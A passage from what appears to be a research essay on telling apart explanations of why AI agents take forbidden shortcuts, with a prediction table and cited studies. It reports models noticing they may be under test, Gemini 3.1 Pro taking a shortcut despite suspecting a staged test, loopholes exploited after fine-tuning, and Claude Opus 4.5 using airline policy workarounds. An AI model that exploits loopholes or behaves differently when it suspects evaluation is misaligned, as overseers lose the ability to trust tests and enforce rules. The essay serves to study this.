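An agent that recognizes a safety test may behave well until the test is over, and so resemble an agent with good values. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the transcripts and readable reasoning from their 1,680 runs and found 11 clear cases where a model mentioned that it might be in a test. Ten of these runs contained no shortcut. In the eleventh, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered that its developers might be testing it with a staged attack, and took the shortcut anyway. The search couldn't detect suspicions that a model never wrote down.

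Experimenters can reduce the problem by keeping the cues the same in every condition. A map with children beside a tempting shortcut looks like a safety test, while one with an empty lane doesn't. So both versions should show the school and the children, but only one should have a wall separating them from the lane. If the van uses the lane only when the wall is there, general caution under observation can't easily explain the difference.

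A change inside the network leaves the cues unchanged. Research on learned helplessness shows how useful this can be. Animals that have received shocks they couldn't escape often fail later to escape shocks they could. For decades, psychologists thought the animals had learned that nothing they did mattered. Another theory is that passivity may be the normal response to long shocks, which animals with control learn to suppress. Both theories predicted the same behaviour.

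As Schulz and Scheuber recount, Amat and colleagues distinguished between the theories using rats that could end their shocks by turning a wheel. They silenced a brain region that, according to the second theory, was responsible for the suppression. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which is what the second theory predicted.

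Qin and colleagues made a comparable change in language models by altering the stored links between items. The resulting "false memories" changed the models' answers in predictable ways. An experimenter might use the same method to make the van's network treat the staff lane as a dead end. The network should then stop choosing the lane if it plans its routes, but not if it follows a fixed habit. Because the prompt stays the same, the difference couldn't be due to the prompt looking like a test or telling a familiar story. The experimenter would also have to check that the change hadn't damaged the van's driving in general.

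### Which cells have studies filled?

This table gives each picture's prediction for each sign. It assumes that the van knows about every change.

| Sign | Gap-seeking optimizer | Agent that weighs harm | Quantilizer | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel becomes worthless | Stops | Stops | Stops if people sometimes do | Drives on |
| A rule closes the best route | Takes the best gap | Takes a gap only if the gain outweighs the harm | Takes gaps at a limited rate | Takes whatever it usually would |
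| The gap becomes rarer in the base distribution | No change | No change | Uses it less | Uses it less |
| The gap becomes harmless | No change | May start to use it | No change | No change |
| The gap stops being useful | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | No change |
| The agent has more time to think | Finds more gaps | Finds more, but rejects the harmful ones | No change at a fixed q | No change |
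| The gap is unlike any in training | Uses it if it scores best | Uses it if the gain outweighs the harm | Rarely uses it | Ignores it |
| The rule's purpose becomes clear | No change | Avoids gaps that defeat a purpose it shares | No change | No change |

*Instrumental Choices* provides the clearest results for language-model agents. Agents took shortcuts more often when the official route was closed, which fits an optimizer, a quantilizer, or an agent that gives the rule some weight but not enough. They hardly ever took a permitted shortcut that didn't help, which is evidence against a habit of taking shortcuts whether or not they are useful, at least where no rule forbids them. The experiment provides less evidence about harm, because permitting a shortcut changes whether it breaks a rule without changing how much damage it does.

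Lyu and colleagues tested how a loophole's rarity affects search by training. In 24 of their runs, they seeded loopholes in the fine-tuning data at three rates. Training led to exploitation in none of the 112 combinations of run and loophole at a rate of 0.3%, 2 of 112 at 1.2%, and 7 of 112 at 4%. The trend narrowly missed statistical significance, but it agrees with their finding that exposure predicts which loophole is exploited first. These results don't show how a finished policy would respond if a gap became rarer.

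The evidence for the last three signs is more indirect. Hägele and colleagues varied how long models reasoned, but measured how consistent their errors were, not how often they used gaps. In SocioHack, training on real regulations helped a model find loopholes in invented institutions. This suggests that some skill transfers, although those loopholes may have resembled ones in its training text. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using its airline workarounds once the policy stated its purpose, as an agent that respects that purpose would. But the new wording also explicitly closed the gap, so a model that simply obeyed the text would have stopped too.
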